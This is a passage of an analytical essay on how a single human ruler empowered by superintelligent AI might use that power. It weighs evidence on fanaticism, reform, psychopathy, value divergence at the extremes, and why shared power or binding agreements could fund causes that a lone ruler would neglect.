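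Muddle, or contradiction among a person's wishes, gives somewhat more reason for optimism. In one version of Yudkowsky's diamond example, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Many fanatics are probably like this. A zealot who burns heretics to save their souls may refuse to hear any doubts about souls, but he would be horrified to learn that he had tortured people for nothing. An AI that took his volition seriously would therefore hesitate to burn heretics for him.

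### People who would rather not find out

Althaus doubts that everyone would be horrified. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism are especially dangerous because they resist the reflection that is supposed to cure them. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid criticism and treat doubt as evil. Some people with malevolent traits dislike their urges and would remove them if they could, but others approve of their urges and see empathy as a weakness. Most selfish people, by contrast, don't particularly object to learning more. A commenter on Habryka's post similarly argued that narcissists find honest reflection painful and may prefer to be praised forever.

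Yudkowsky's definition of volition includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors point out that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less willing to compromise. They imagine a theocrat who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after decades of ordering torture and executions for his faith. Accepting the truth would mean admitting that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were mostly right. They ask whether an AI that cared about what he wanted might spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs instead.

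People have tried to change the world to fit their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did it partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. A ruler with godlike powers could do far more. Habryka expects that belief in hell would rarely survive full knowledge of the world. One commenter replied that some believers may have come to want hell for its own sake, as part of a just world, and would still want it after losing their faith in God. Another added that a ruler who had always believed that God approves of hell might conclude that he was now the god and that he approved of it too.

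In a pilot survey by Althaus, 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all the sinners. He doesn't say how many people took part, so the figure is only a rough indication. For the larger study in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, he and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted a respondent as "consistent and concerning" only if that person agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, answered "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

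| Countries | Share who gave all three answers |
|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | 11 to 14% |
| China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | 19 to 25% |

Most people in the British and Chinese samples were atheists or agnostics. Unless nearly everyone who wanted hell to exist came from the religious minority, a person can want hell without believing in God. This supports the commenter who thought people could keep wanting hell after losing their faith. People who wanted hell also tended to score higher on a test of sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25, so most of them were probably not sadists in the ordinary sense. They wanted to see people who deserve punishment get it.

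The survey doesn't show that one adult in eight would actually torture someone. Participants in online surveys often click through quickly to earn more per hour, many in this one gave contradictory answers, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. People also endorse imaginary punishments that they would never carry out. Someone who ticks "forever" while thinking of a child murderer might well relent after watching the punishment for an afternoon. The survey didn't measure what people would want after reflecting, which is what the dispute is about.

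### How many fanatics could change?

The same essay is the source of the count of more than 500 million fanatics that Habryka criticized as inflated. His more important criticism for a sole ruler is that he thinks virtually all fanatics are capable of reform. The essay describes the fanatic as "essentially incorrigible", though it adds that many can reform. Habryka thinks people are fundamentalists mainly because those around them are, and that most would stop if the people around them pushed back. He cites no data on how many fanatics mellow, and his criticism doesn't apply to the hell survey, whose questions were different.

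Research on people who have left extremist groups supports him in part. Fanatics do quit, but often for reasons other than a change in their beliefs. In *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier and colleagues examined 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. Those who left were more likely to give practical reasons, such as quarrels with leaders, disappointment with the group's strategy, or exhaustion, than to say they had stopped believing in the cause.

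Others do change their minds. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which is notorious for picketing funerals. She left in 2012 after long arguments with strangers on Twitter. One of them pointed out that the church's call to execute gay people was hard to reconcile with Jesus telling a crowd that only someone without sin should throw the first stone. Optimists have this kind of change in mind, in which a person discovers that her own beliefs conflict.

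Pete Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists for *Addicted to Hate*. Many had rejected racism and were ashamed of it, but still had flashes of hatred they didn't want and couldn't fully control. If people like these could edit their own minds, they would probably remove the hatred for good. They are real examples of Yudkowsky's Fred, who hated Steve and hoped to stop hating anyone.

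Whole countries can change too, though people's beliefs sometimes change more slowly. In postwar surveys of American-occupied Germany, around half of respondents said Nazism had been a good idea, badly carried out. Yet West Germany became a peaceful democracy, and most Germans of later generations rejected Nazism. Voigtländer and Voth (2015) found that Germans who had been at school under the Nazis were still more antisemitic half a century later than those born earlier or later. Much of the improvement therefore came from new generations growing up, and if AI stops a ruler from ageing, no new generation will replace that ruler.

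For most of these people, somebody else changed their surroundings. They lost a war, fell out with their comrades or met people who disagreed with them and kept talking to them. One commenter argued this against Habryka, saying that people can stay committed to an ideology for a very long time if it keeps their social surroundings stable. A sole ruler chooses his own surroundings. He can't lose a war, and anyone who argues with him does so with his permission. If most fanatics reform only when the people around them push back, a fanatic who rules alone is less likely to reform than the others.

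### Can anyone treat psychopathy?

The evidence on treating callous people is less encouraging, but it isn't hopeless. From the late 1960s, a psychiatric hospital at Penetanguishene in Ontario ran a programme in which offenders spent up to 80 hours a week in group therapy, most of it led by the patients. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) compared them with similar offenders who had gone to prison. Among men who were not psychopaths, 22 percent of the treated group later committed a violent offence, compared with 39 percent of the untreated group. The programme seemed to do harm to psychopaths, since 77 percent of those treated became violent again, compared with 55 percent of those untreated.

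One explanation is that the psychopaths learned how other people feel and used that knowledge to manipulate them. But the programme was strange and often coercive. Staff gave patients LSD and locked groups of them naked in a windowless room for days at a time, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of good treatment.

A later programme in Wisconsin, the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center, did better. Its staff work closely with violent teenage boys and reward them daily for small improvements. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) studied 141 boys with strong psychopathic features. In the two years after their release, those who had been in ordinary juvenile institutions were more than twice as likely to commit violent offences as those treated at Mendota. The researchers didn't assign the boys at random, though they tried to correct for differences between the groups.

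These studies counted crimes, so they can't show whether anyone came to care about other people. A boy who learns that he loses privileges when he is violent may behave better, but that lesson wouldn't protect people living under him if he became a sole ruler, because nobody could take anything away from him. An advanced AI might find a treatment that restores concern for others directly, perhaps by changing the brain, but the ruler would have to want it. The teenagers at Mendota had no choice about being there, and few callous people seek treatment for their lack of guilt.

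### The ruler who never reflects

So far the argument has assumed that the ruler reflects, even if he does it badly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Habryka's post, raised the hypothesis that Putin very likely wouldn't reflect or change his mind on anything crucial, even with a superintelligence that did what he wanted. Stein-Perlman had no strong view on whether this was true. Under this hypothesis, Putin might not make himself more intelligent either, or even send out probes to settle other stars. Another participant found this plausible but thought Putin wasn't unusual, because plenty of people in any country have no interest in examining their values.

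Habryka answered this by pointing to the centuries Putin would have. Over that time, he argued, Putin would at least want to become smarter and would be unlikely to give up an improvement once he had it, so even small improvements would add up. This is plausible for intelligence, because a man who wanted to live forever and outwit any possible enemy would have good reason to think faster and remember more.

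But he could do all of that without asking whether his aims were good. Intelligence helps people find out what is true and get what they want, and a ruler who wants monuments to his mother would use it to design better monuments. When the psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested 21 of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg, all of them scored above average on an intelligence test, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Among ordinary people, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) found hardly any connection between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. Within the human range, intelligence doesn't seem to make people kind, but nobody has tested minds far beyond that range.

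Greater intelligence can change values indirectly, when a person notices a conflict between two things they care about. A cleverer ruler might see that his plan for a new capital would flood a valley he loved as a boy. He would see no such conflict if the plan harmed only people he had never cared about. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom Althaus quotes, sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would end up nice after becoming rich, powerful or superhuman.

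Even people who examine their values may not change their behavior. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60 percent of those who taught ethics thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45 percent of the non-philosophers. Students may be more likely to change. When Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) had some classes discuss the ethics of eating meat, the share of those students' campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while the share for other students didn't change.

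A ruler would find it easier than an ethicist to act on a new opinion, because he could have excellent meat without killing anything and could help people with resources he would hardly miss. If he came to think that he should treat others better, he would probably do it. But he might never come to think so. The professors chose to study ethics, and the students had a teacher who put the question to them, whereas nobody could make a sole ruler consider it.

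The long future Habryka appeals to could give a ruler more time to become kinder. One commenter thought that callous people would at least want the freedom to go on having new thoughts, and that some of those thoughts might lead them to care. But a ruler would also have more time to become alarmed by how much he was changing and lock in the values he had. If the chance of that were 5 percent in each century, the chance that he would do it within 2,000 years would be about 64 percent.

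## What happens to small kindnesses and hatreds when one person can reshape everything?

A ruler could keep his current values and still surprise everyone, because he has never had the means to act on them fully. Two people who agree about nearly everything in ordinary life may want to use a galaxy in very different ways.

Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while the strictest negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic, which would prevent 100 units of suffering and add 20 units of happiness, or a park, which would prevent 10 and add 40. The classical utilitarian scores the clinic at 120 and the park at 50, while the negative utilitarian scores them at 100 and 10. Both vote for the clinic, and they might vote the same way all their lives.

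They would disagree about what to do with an empty galaxy that could hold a trillion people, each of whom would have 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering over a lifetime. The classical utilitarian scores a full galaxy at 999 trillion and starts building. The negative utilitarian scores it at minus one trillion and leaves the galaxy empty, since an empty one scores zero. He might let the people already alive live out their lives, but after decades of paying for hospitals, he would have decided that almost nobody else should ever exist.

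### Values pushed to the limit

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, uses these two groups to raise a problem about trusting anyone with unlimited power. He starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Exam results are a fair guide to how well a school teaches until the school starts drilling pupils only for the exam. In the version called extremal Goodhart, two standards agree about familiar options but not about extreme ones. Someone who searches hard enough for the best outcome by one standard will end up far from the familiar options, and the outcome they choose may be no better by the other standard than one picked at random.

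Yudkowsky and others use this kind of reasoning about AI. They worry that an AI with nearly the right values would turn the universe into something worthless, like the stock example of a universe of paperclips. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI gets human values right except for boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with such a future. Anyone who condemns the AI on these grounds seems committed to condemning his friends as well. Even classical utilitarians might split into camps with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each camp would then regard the others' universes as wasted.

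Yudkowsky also argues that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. The same is true of people. Reflection might bring everyone's values close enough together to avoid the problem, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without that hypothesis, the argument leads to the bleak conclusion that each person can trust only themselves with the future, and only as they are today, since reading a book or falling in love might change them slightly. Carlsmith describes this conclusion to show where the premises lead, and doesn't hold it himself.

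How bad this would be depends on how the agreement between two people breaks down. Suppose Ann's and Ben's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If Ann picks her favourite from a million futures, it will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average for her. Ben's rating of it will average about 4.4, compared with 4.9 for his own favourite, so he loses only a tenth of what he could have gained over an average future. Imperfect agreement alone therefore doesn't make Ann's choice worthless to Ben. The correlation itself has to fail among extreme futures, as it does for the two utilitarians. Carlsmith accepts that the argument isn't conclusive, and that someone would have to explain when and why such failures happen.

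He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track in the middle of the network, so it hardly matters which train you take there. Further out, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral system approves of giving to charity, but Alexander says a religious system pushed to its limit might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and a utilitarian one might fill the universe with rats on heroin.

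Few people follow a theory that far, though. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that people mostly use moral theories to justify what they already feel like doing, and that, given real power, they would revise a theory that told them to do something appalling. This seems right about most people, and it fits the ethics professors who condemned eating meat but kept eating it. A negative utilitarian who controlled a galaxy might find that he wanted children to live and play there. The exceptions would be people who take pride in following an argument to its conclusion, whatever it is.

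### Do humans do better than paperclips?

Carlsmith thinks that "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips", both in not killing everyone and in making the future a nice place to live, but he doesn't argue for this at length. A more pessimistic reader said that most people's extrapolated values would look like those of a British lottery winner notorious for squandering £9.7 million. Someone else looked up where the money went and counted gifts of £1 million each to the winner's mother, aunt and sister, and £1.4 million to his former wife, who had a new baby. These gifts add up to £4.4 million, almost half the money, though all of it went to family.

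Steven Byrnes is more doubtful that people would agree after ideal reflection. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he guessed that Yudkowsky is wrong to think humans are similar enough to arrive at the same morality. A month earlier, in *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes (2023) had traced people's desires and values to valence, roughly how appealing or unappealing a thought feels. If values grow out of feelings, and feelings differ with people's genes and upbringing, there is no obvious reason to expect people's values to converge.

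Byrnes is much more positive about ordinary life. He says that hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and that most people care about each other's wishes for their own sake. He estimates that about 1 percent deal with others purely for advantage. But he allows that if Alice had total power and filled the galaxies with what she liked best, Bob might hate the result as much as he would hate galaxies full of paperclips. So the decency people see in their neighbours is good evidence of how a ruler would treat a village, but weaker evidence of what he would do with whole galaxies.

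Another reader suggested that two people's values could remain compatible even when taken to the limit. Ann's tastes don't need to resemble Ben's if she also wants Ben to get what he wants. However far she then pursues her own values, doing so includes fulfilling Ben's wishes. This is the kind of kindness Christiano had in mind, and it protects people much better than a ruler's good taste does. The reader thought it at least plausible that such a wish would survive reflection, provided the right person was in charge.

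Without it, even real kindness can become strange. A commenter on Habryka's post joked that people who love to help must want a world with plenty of suffering people in it. A surgeon, for example, might live for the moment when a patient's family thanks him. In a hospital, he gets that moment by making patients well, which is what they want too. If he ruled everything and his AI could prevent all injuries, he would have to choose between being needed and letting people stay well.

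### Which wants grow with resources?

By the earlier arithmetic, a slightly kind ruler might give away nearly everything or nothing, depending on whether his own wants level off (saturate). Carlsmith is wary of assuming that they do. He also asks why, if saturation is such a good solution, people couldn't give an AI wants that saturate.

Some wants clearly level off. A person can eat only one dinner at a time and sleep in only one bed. Revenge on particular people is also limited, because there are only so many of them.

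Status is harder to classify. A sole ruler already ranks above everyone, so he doesn't need more stars to stay on top. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* thought that grandiose people are never satisfied and that a man like Putin would look for rivals among distant civilizations, though nobody knows whether any exist. Habryka replied that picking fights with them would be a stupid mistake, and that a capable AI would tell him so. The commenter answered that it might not be a mistake by Putin's standards, since Putin might care less about the risks than most people do.

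Someone who wants to live as long as possible could use any amount of energy. The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules before it dies. If a ruler could store all of that, it would supply a court of a thousand people, at 10 kilowatts each, for about 4 × 10^29 years. A second star like the Sun would double that time, so a ruler who valued every extra year equally would always want another star. Letting sunlight reach Earth throughout the Sun's life would take only half a billionth of the Sun's energy, but it would shorten the court's future by about 2 × 10^20 years.

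Even very slight impatience changes this. Suppose he cares about each year one billionth less than the year before. All future years together then matter to him only as much as a billion years at full value. He would stop caring what happened long before the first star's energy ran out, so he would have no use for a second. Most people care less about next century than about next week, which suggests that the wish to live forever usually saturates. But an immortal ruler might come to see this impatience as a defect and ask the AI to remove it.

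If someone valued each additional copy of himself as much as the last, he would always want more. Few people say they want endless copies of themselves, but nobody has been able to make them.

Other wants depend on particular people rather than on resources. One commenter asked, calling it a caveman's question, whether Putin would force every woman on Earth into his harem. Real rulers have done this on a smaller scale. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, kept hundreds of concubines, many of them enslaved, and a French visitor reported that he had more than 1,100 children. Abundance doesn't protect people from a wish like this, because a ruler who wants a certain woman, or wants his old teacher to apologize every morning, can't get that from a star's resources unless he will accept a copy of the person.

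### A small court, or a universe of grandchildren

Habryka thinks even a ruler who enjoyed terrorizing people would probably do it only near himself, while a vast civilization flourished elsewhere. Thane Ruthenis, the LessWrong commenter who imagined the dictator hoarding resources in his small bubble, asked why that civilization would exist at all. A very selfish ruler might not care whether distant strangers were ever born. He might keep only a small court whose members lived and died at his whim.

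Habryka pictures the terrorized court as a tiny part of a flourishing universe, but in Ruthenis's picture the court is the whole universe. About as many people are then terrorized as are happy, and the same cruelty has nothing to outweigh it. Ruthenis thought such a universe might be worse than nothing, and at best would be astronomically less good than it could have been. A ruler could bring this about just by being callous and not caring about large numbers, without any ideology or unusual sadism. Such indifference to numbers is common, since hardly anyone feels a million times worse about a million deaths than about one.

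Habryka replied that nearly everyone hopes for children and grandchildren, and that this wish would eventually be enough to fill the universe. The arithmetic works if families are large enough. If the ruler and his partner have three children, and every later couple in the family does the same, each generation is one and a half times as large as the one before, and the 55th has more than eight billion people. At 30 years per generation, that takes about 1,650 years. The ruler wouldn't have to want billions of descendants himself, as long as he let his descendants have the children they wanted.

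With smaller families, the same wish would not spread the ruler's descendants to the stars. Couples in nearly all rich countries now average fewer than two children. If the ruler's family averaged 1.5 per couple, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the last, and even if nobody ever died, the whole family would level off at about eight people. People who never aged might have another child every few centuries, which would be enough to restart the growth, though a man who expects to live forever has one less reason to want heirs.

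He might also see his children as competitors. If he were hoarding energy for himself, he would have to give some of it up, because every new branch of the family would want a star. But if nobody could remove him, he would have no reason to fear his family as Mehmed III did. When Mehmed became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled so that none of them could claim the throne.

Even if Habryka is right about descendants, they aren't the eight billion people now alive. Those people would benefit if the ruler's children married into other families, because he would then share great-grandchildren with a growing number of strangers. They would gain little if he made his descendants without outside partners, as an advanced AI could presumably help him do.

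### Hatred of one man

Habryka points out that a ruler who hates a man named Bob can keep him on Earth and hurt him forever, and can do the same to thousands of others. To spoil the rest of the universe, the ruler would have to make trillions of copies of Bob to hurt. Habryka thinks this would be odd, because the ruler would have to be consumed by a very crude hatred while holding a fairly sophisticated view of identity, in which hurting a copy of Bob counts as hurting Bob.

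Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, thought this account of hatred was much too cognitive. He described an obsessive hater who feels that Bob can never suffer enough. Once Bob's pain can't be increased, this person makes another Bob because nothing else feels like an increase, without reasoning about identity. Each copy brings brief relief before the urge returns. Sotala also described a second type, who posts flashing images on a forum for people with epilepsy because it is funny to be so pointlessly cruel. Such a person might torture a trillion Bobs just to be able to say he had done it.

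This kind of compulsion might or might not survive reflection, but there is some historical evidence that hatred doesn't always stop when its first target can't be hurt any further. In 1661, Charles II's government dug up Oliver Cromwell, who had been dead for more than two years, and hanged his body. In 1402, the Chinese scholar Fang Xiaoru refused to write a proclamation for the Yongle Emperor, who had just seized the throne. According to traditional accounts, the emperor executed him and 873 of his relatives, friends and students.

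They also stopped, and Yongle went on to build the Forbidden City and send out fleets, which suggests that Fang wasn't always on his mind. He had a political reason to make an example of Fang. Sotala's hater would have to keep returning to Bob for thousands of years, even with every other pleasure available to him. Such people probably exist, but most grudges seem to be more like Yongle's. They can spread to hundreds of people who did nothing and still be tiny compared with a galaxy.

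A participant in the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* made the same distinction between cruel wishes that grow with the population and those that don't. They could just about believe that 5 to 50 percent of people would take revenge on particular enemies, or even a whole class of them, and otherwise be nice, though even that range seemed high to them. They called these futures very unfortunate but fairly good compared with the alternatives.

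That judgment depends on whether a great deal of happiness can make up for a few people's endless torture. Habryka asked a critic to imagine a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people would presumably accept such a life. The critic answered that endless torture may be worse than the same amount of torture spread over separate moments, partly because it is continuous, and that one person's good experiences may not cancel another's bad ones. The second point is hard to dismiss because the person who suffers in Habryka's example also gets the 10,000 good years, whereas Bob gets none.

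### A taste for cruelty

A ruler who enjoys cruelty in general is a different problem. One commenter thought that people who love torture would find beauty and depth in it, as others do in art. The commenter expected them to experiment with new kinds of cruelty, perhaps invent new kinds of goodness in order to destroy them, and want the people they loved to enjoy cruelty too. People who love music want new songs as well as the ones that already exist, and the commenter saw no reason why a taste for cruelty wouldn't keep growing in the same way.

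Habryka agreed that his argument about Bob doesn't cover this case, and relied instead on the claim that such people are extremely rare. He has no other reply, because the commenter's reasoning is sound. Cruelty wouldn't even need to be the ruler's main interest. If he controlled a galaxy of a hundred billion stars and devoted a millionth of it to cruelty, that would still be a hundred thousand stars.

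So a hateful ruler and a sadistic one might look equally frightening today, when each can fill only a few prisons, but differ enormously once each controls a galaxy, except to the hateful ruler's enemies.

### Suffering that nobody wants

A ruler who wished nobody any harm could still cause suffering as a side effect. Factory farmers, for example, make chickens suffer because they want cheap meat, not because they want the chickens to suffer. One of Habryka's critics worried that the same thing could happen on a larger scale to animals kept for food and digital minds kept for work.

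Habryka thinks extreme efficiency would remove the suffering. The best possible design for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat growing by itself, or something more like a factory, rather than a cow. More generally, he expects a mind perfectly designed for any purpose to contain only what serves that purpose. Suffering probably evolved because it helped animals survive, and a mind made from scratch for another job wouldn't inherit it. If some suffering did remain, a ruler who cared even a tiny bit about it could have the AI find another method.

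This may well be right about the perfect cow, but partial gains in efficiency can make things worse. Breeders have been redesigning chickens for decades, and the birds now reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. When Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 British broiler chickens, more than a quarter had trouble walking, largely because they had grown so fast. The breeders made the chicken suit their purpose better but did not remove its capacity for pain. A ruler with a superintelligent AI might pass through this stage quickly, or he might stop there if he insisted on meat from a real animal.

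Digital minds might also suffer, because suffering may be useful for more than survival in the wild. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, since nothing makes them stop walking on a broken ankle. An engineer designing a robot or a digital worker might want a signal that overrides everything else when things go wrong, and nobody knows whether such a signal has to hurt. The ruler's first digital workers might also be copies of human minds, if copying turned out to be easier than designing new ones, and those copies would have the human capacity to suffer.

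Habryka's critic also questioned how much a minuscule concern would achieve. It is enough to prevent suffering only if a painless alternative is almost as good for the ruler and he has no other reason to prefer the painful method. He might prefer it for efficiency, but also out of ignorance, curiosity or taste. Suppose a ruler loves unspoiled nature and has his AI make a thousand planets like Earth. Earth has roughly 50 billion wild birds, so he would create about 50 trillion. Most birds die young, many from hunger, cold or predators. He wants real birds, so a more efficient one that felt nothing wouldn't satisfy him. He might be slightly sorry about the nestlings and still think that protecting them would spoil the planets.

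### Would the happy minds be empty too?

Habryka applies the same reasoning to the flatterers and beaten enemies a ruler might create for his own satisfaction, and expects they would have too little inner life to suffer.

A commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* asked why this reasoning should apply only to bad outcomes. Habryka expects the same ruler to fill the universe with happy, conscious people. But if a ruler's slaves would lack consciousness unless he cares about the full depth of their submission, his citizens should also lack it unless he cares about the full depth of their happiness. If he just likes to look down from a balcony on cheerful crowds, the most efficient way to satisfy him is with smiling figures that aren't conscious. They wouldn't suffer, but they wouldn't enjoy anything either, and the optimistic future would consist largely of such figures.

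Habryka could answer that people want different things from those they love than from those they use. A father wants his daughter to be happy even when he isn't there to see it, so a convincing puppet wouldn't satisfy him. Most parents seem to feel this way. If the ruler feels the same about his family and friends, he has a reason to make sure they are real people and not puppets. This answer fits Habryka's emphasis on rulers' friendships, but it gives the ruler less reason to care whether the crowd under the balcony is real, unless his affection extends to them.

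The same answer also brings back some of the suffering. Sadists care whether the pain is real. Another commenter described acquaintances who enjoy crushing other people's wills and brag about being cold-blooded killers at work and in amateur sports. They need victims with wills of their own. Admiration can also require a real person, because praise means more when it comes from someone who could have withheld it. A ruler who felt that way would want courtiers with minds of their own, who could then suffer under him.

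Another commenter gave a better reason to treat the good and bad cases differently. People want some things only for the feeling they get from them, which is why they stop watching a dull film. They want other things regardless of how they feel, as when an exhausted parent gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby. The commenter thought people want to dominate others only for the feeling. If so, a ruler could ask his AI for that feeling, stronger than any real tyrant has ever had it, without any victims. He would still care about his children, because parents want their children to actually be happy.

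Habryka himself rejected this supporting argument. He doubted that most people would choose to have pleasant feelings produced directly in their brains, and pointed out that any wish can be redescribed as a wish for the feeling of having it fulfilled. The commenter wouldn't have bet the fate of the world on the idea either. A bully may well want a victim's fear to be real, just as a parent wants a child's happiness to be real.

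## How does one ruler compare with shared power, an AI's own values, or extinction?

Whether people should accept a sole ruler depends partly on the alternatives. Many people could share power, an AI could act on its own values, or humanity could die out.

If people share power equally, each of them starts with some resources and can use them to have a good life without anyone's permission or a ruler's kindness. Animals, digital minds and people who don't exist yet would still depend on the kindness of whoever holds power. Ten thousand slightly kind people could do more for them than one slightly kind ruler, because the ten thousand can make a deal with each other.

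### Why a crowd might give when a ruler would not

Suppose 10,000 people each hold one unit of resources. Each values a unit spent on themselves at 1 and a unit spent on a cause they all care about, such as protecting animals, at 0.001. If one of them owned all 10,000 units, he would give nothing, because each unit would do a thousand times more for him if he kept it. But if all 10,000 agree to give their units to the cause, each person gives up 1 and gains

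10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

Everyone is better off by their own standards, and the animals get everything instead of nothing, although nobody has become any kinder.

Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) describes the same effect in a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. Giving away a dollar is worth only a cent to him, so he keeps it. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble brings the peasants $1,000, which is worth $10 to him, so he would vote for a heavy income tax even though he gives nothing voluntarily.

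Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, applied this idea to the far future in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). In its model, people can spend $100 trillion on ordinary comforts, copies of themselves, or a shared cause that everyone values a little, such as creating new civilizations full of happy people. Extra comforts matter less the more a person already has. Each person values the copies 5 billion times as much as the shared cause.

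| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people with a binding agreement | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

If people care this little about the shared cause, it gets nothing unless at least 5 billion of them take part. But Forethought thinks people might value their private projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared cause, and then a much smaller group would be enough.

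### What the agreement needs

The agreement has to be enforceable. In the example with 10,000 people, someone who keeps his unit while everybody else gives theirs ends up with 10.999 instead of 10. Everyone faces the same temptation, and if everyone gives in, the animals get nothing.

A contract that takes effect only if all 10,000 people sign would remove the temptation to leave the contribution to others, but a single holdout could block it. If 9,000 signatures are enough, each person can hope that 9,000 others will sign instead. Advanced technology might not help, because people who expected such a contract could edit their own minds to stop caring about animals. They would not be asked to contribute, and the animals would still get help if enough other people still cared.

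For these reasons, Forethought favours a government that can tax people for causes they vote for. Christiano likewise rejects the economist David Friedman's claim that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes. Friedman's father, Milton, described the problem with relying on donations in 1962, when he wrote that people might be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did. But a government strong enough to tax the owners of galaxies would also be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to become a sole ruler.

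The result also depends on whether people's wants for themselves can be fully met. Suppose each person needs only one unit of resources, and values a unit spent on animals at 0.00001 of that one. A ruler with 10,000 units keeps one and spends the other 9,999 on animals. If 10,000 people have one unit each, they spend nothing on animals, even if they can make a binding agreement, because each would give up a unit worth 1 for a total benefit to animals that they value at 0.1. One ruler is therefore better in this case if you care only about the animals, but sharing the resources gives all 10,000 people what they want for themselves, instead of just the ruler.

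Many people today seem to give away a fairly fixed part of their income and don't give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If they gave away galaxies the same way, neither sharing power nor making agreements would change how much a cause received.

One reader of *Moral public goods* objected that Christiano's nobles are charitable enough to vote for the tax but never to give anything themselves, and doubted that many real people are like this. Foreign aid gives some support to this doubt. Rich countries can tax their citizens and have had a target since 1970 of giving 0.7 percent of national income, but most have never met it. Their voters may care very little about foreigners, or they may care but expect other countries not to pay.

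An agreement can also fund something narrow or horrible. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit spent on himself at 1, a unit spent on his nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on everybody at 0.0001. For each unit he gives, a deal with a billion compatriots is worth 10 million to him, while a deal with all 10 billion people is worth only 1 million. He will choose the national deal, and foreigners will have to depend on their own countries' wealth. People could also pool their resources to punish sinners, and the survey about hell suggests that this would have supporters in every country.

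A sole ruler might be able to join an agreement with people he will never meet. If the universe is big enough, it may contain many other rulers who think much as he does. His choice to give would then be evidence that they are giving too, although he has no effect on them. If he treats this evidence as a reason to act, he may conclude that each unit he gives comes with a vast number of units from others. Forethought takes the idea seriously and notes that it would give even a world dictator a reason to fund shared causes. But it would work only on a ruler who accepted an unusual theory of how to make decisions and cared about people he could never see, so it isn't much to rely on.

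### Trade between people who want different things

People with different values can still trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same values, and they put more hope in bargaining. For example, most people might want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a few utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, wherever in the universe it exists. The majority could have the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

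Trade can also help those who have nothing to trade. If most people don't care whether their digital workers suffer, but could prevent the suffering at little cost, a small group that does care could pay the owners to prevent it. This group would have nothing to offer a sole ruler, because he would already own everything.

Only one person in a million might believe that some planets should stay untouched forever. If a lottery picks the sole ruler, the people who hold this view have a one-in-a-million chance of getting anything, unless the winner happens to indulge them. If everyone gets an equal share, they are certain to get a millionth of the universe, and they can trade some of it for the planets they like best. MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a very good future because, with only a few people in charge, the best moral views may have nobody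 to bargain for them.

Some disagreements leave little room for trade. Two groups that want to fill every galaxy with temples, each to a different god, can do little better than divide the galaxies, because no temple will satisfy both. A third group that mostly wants to protect forests could make a better deal with either. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a majority might ban whatever a minority values most.

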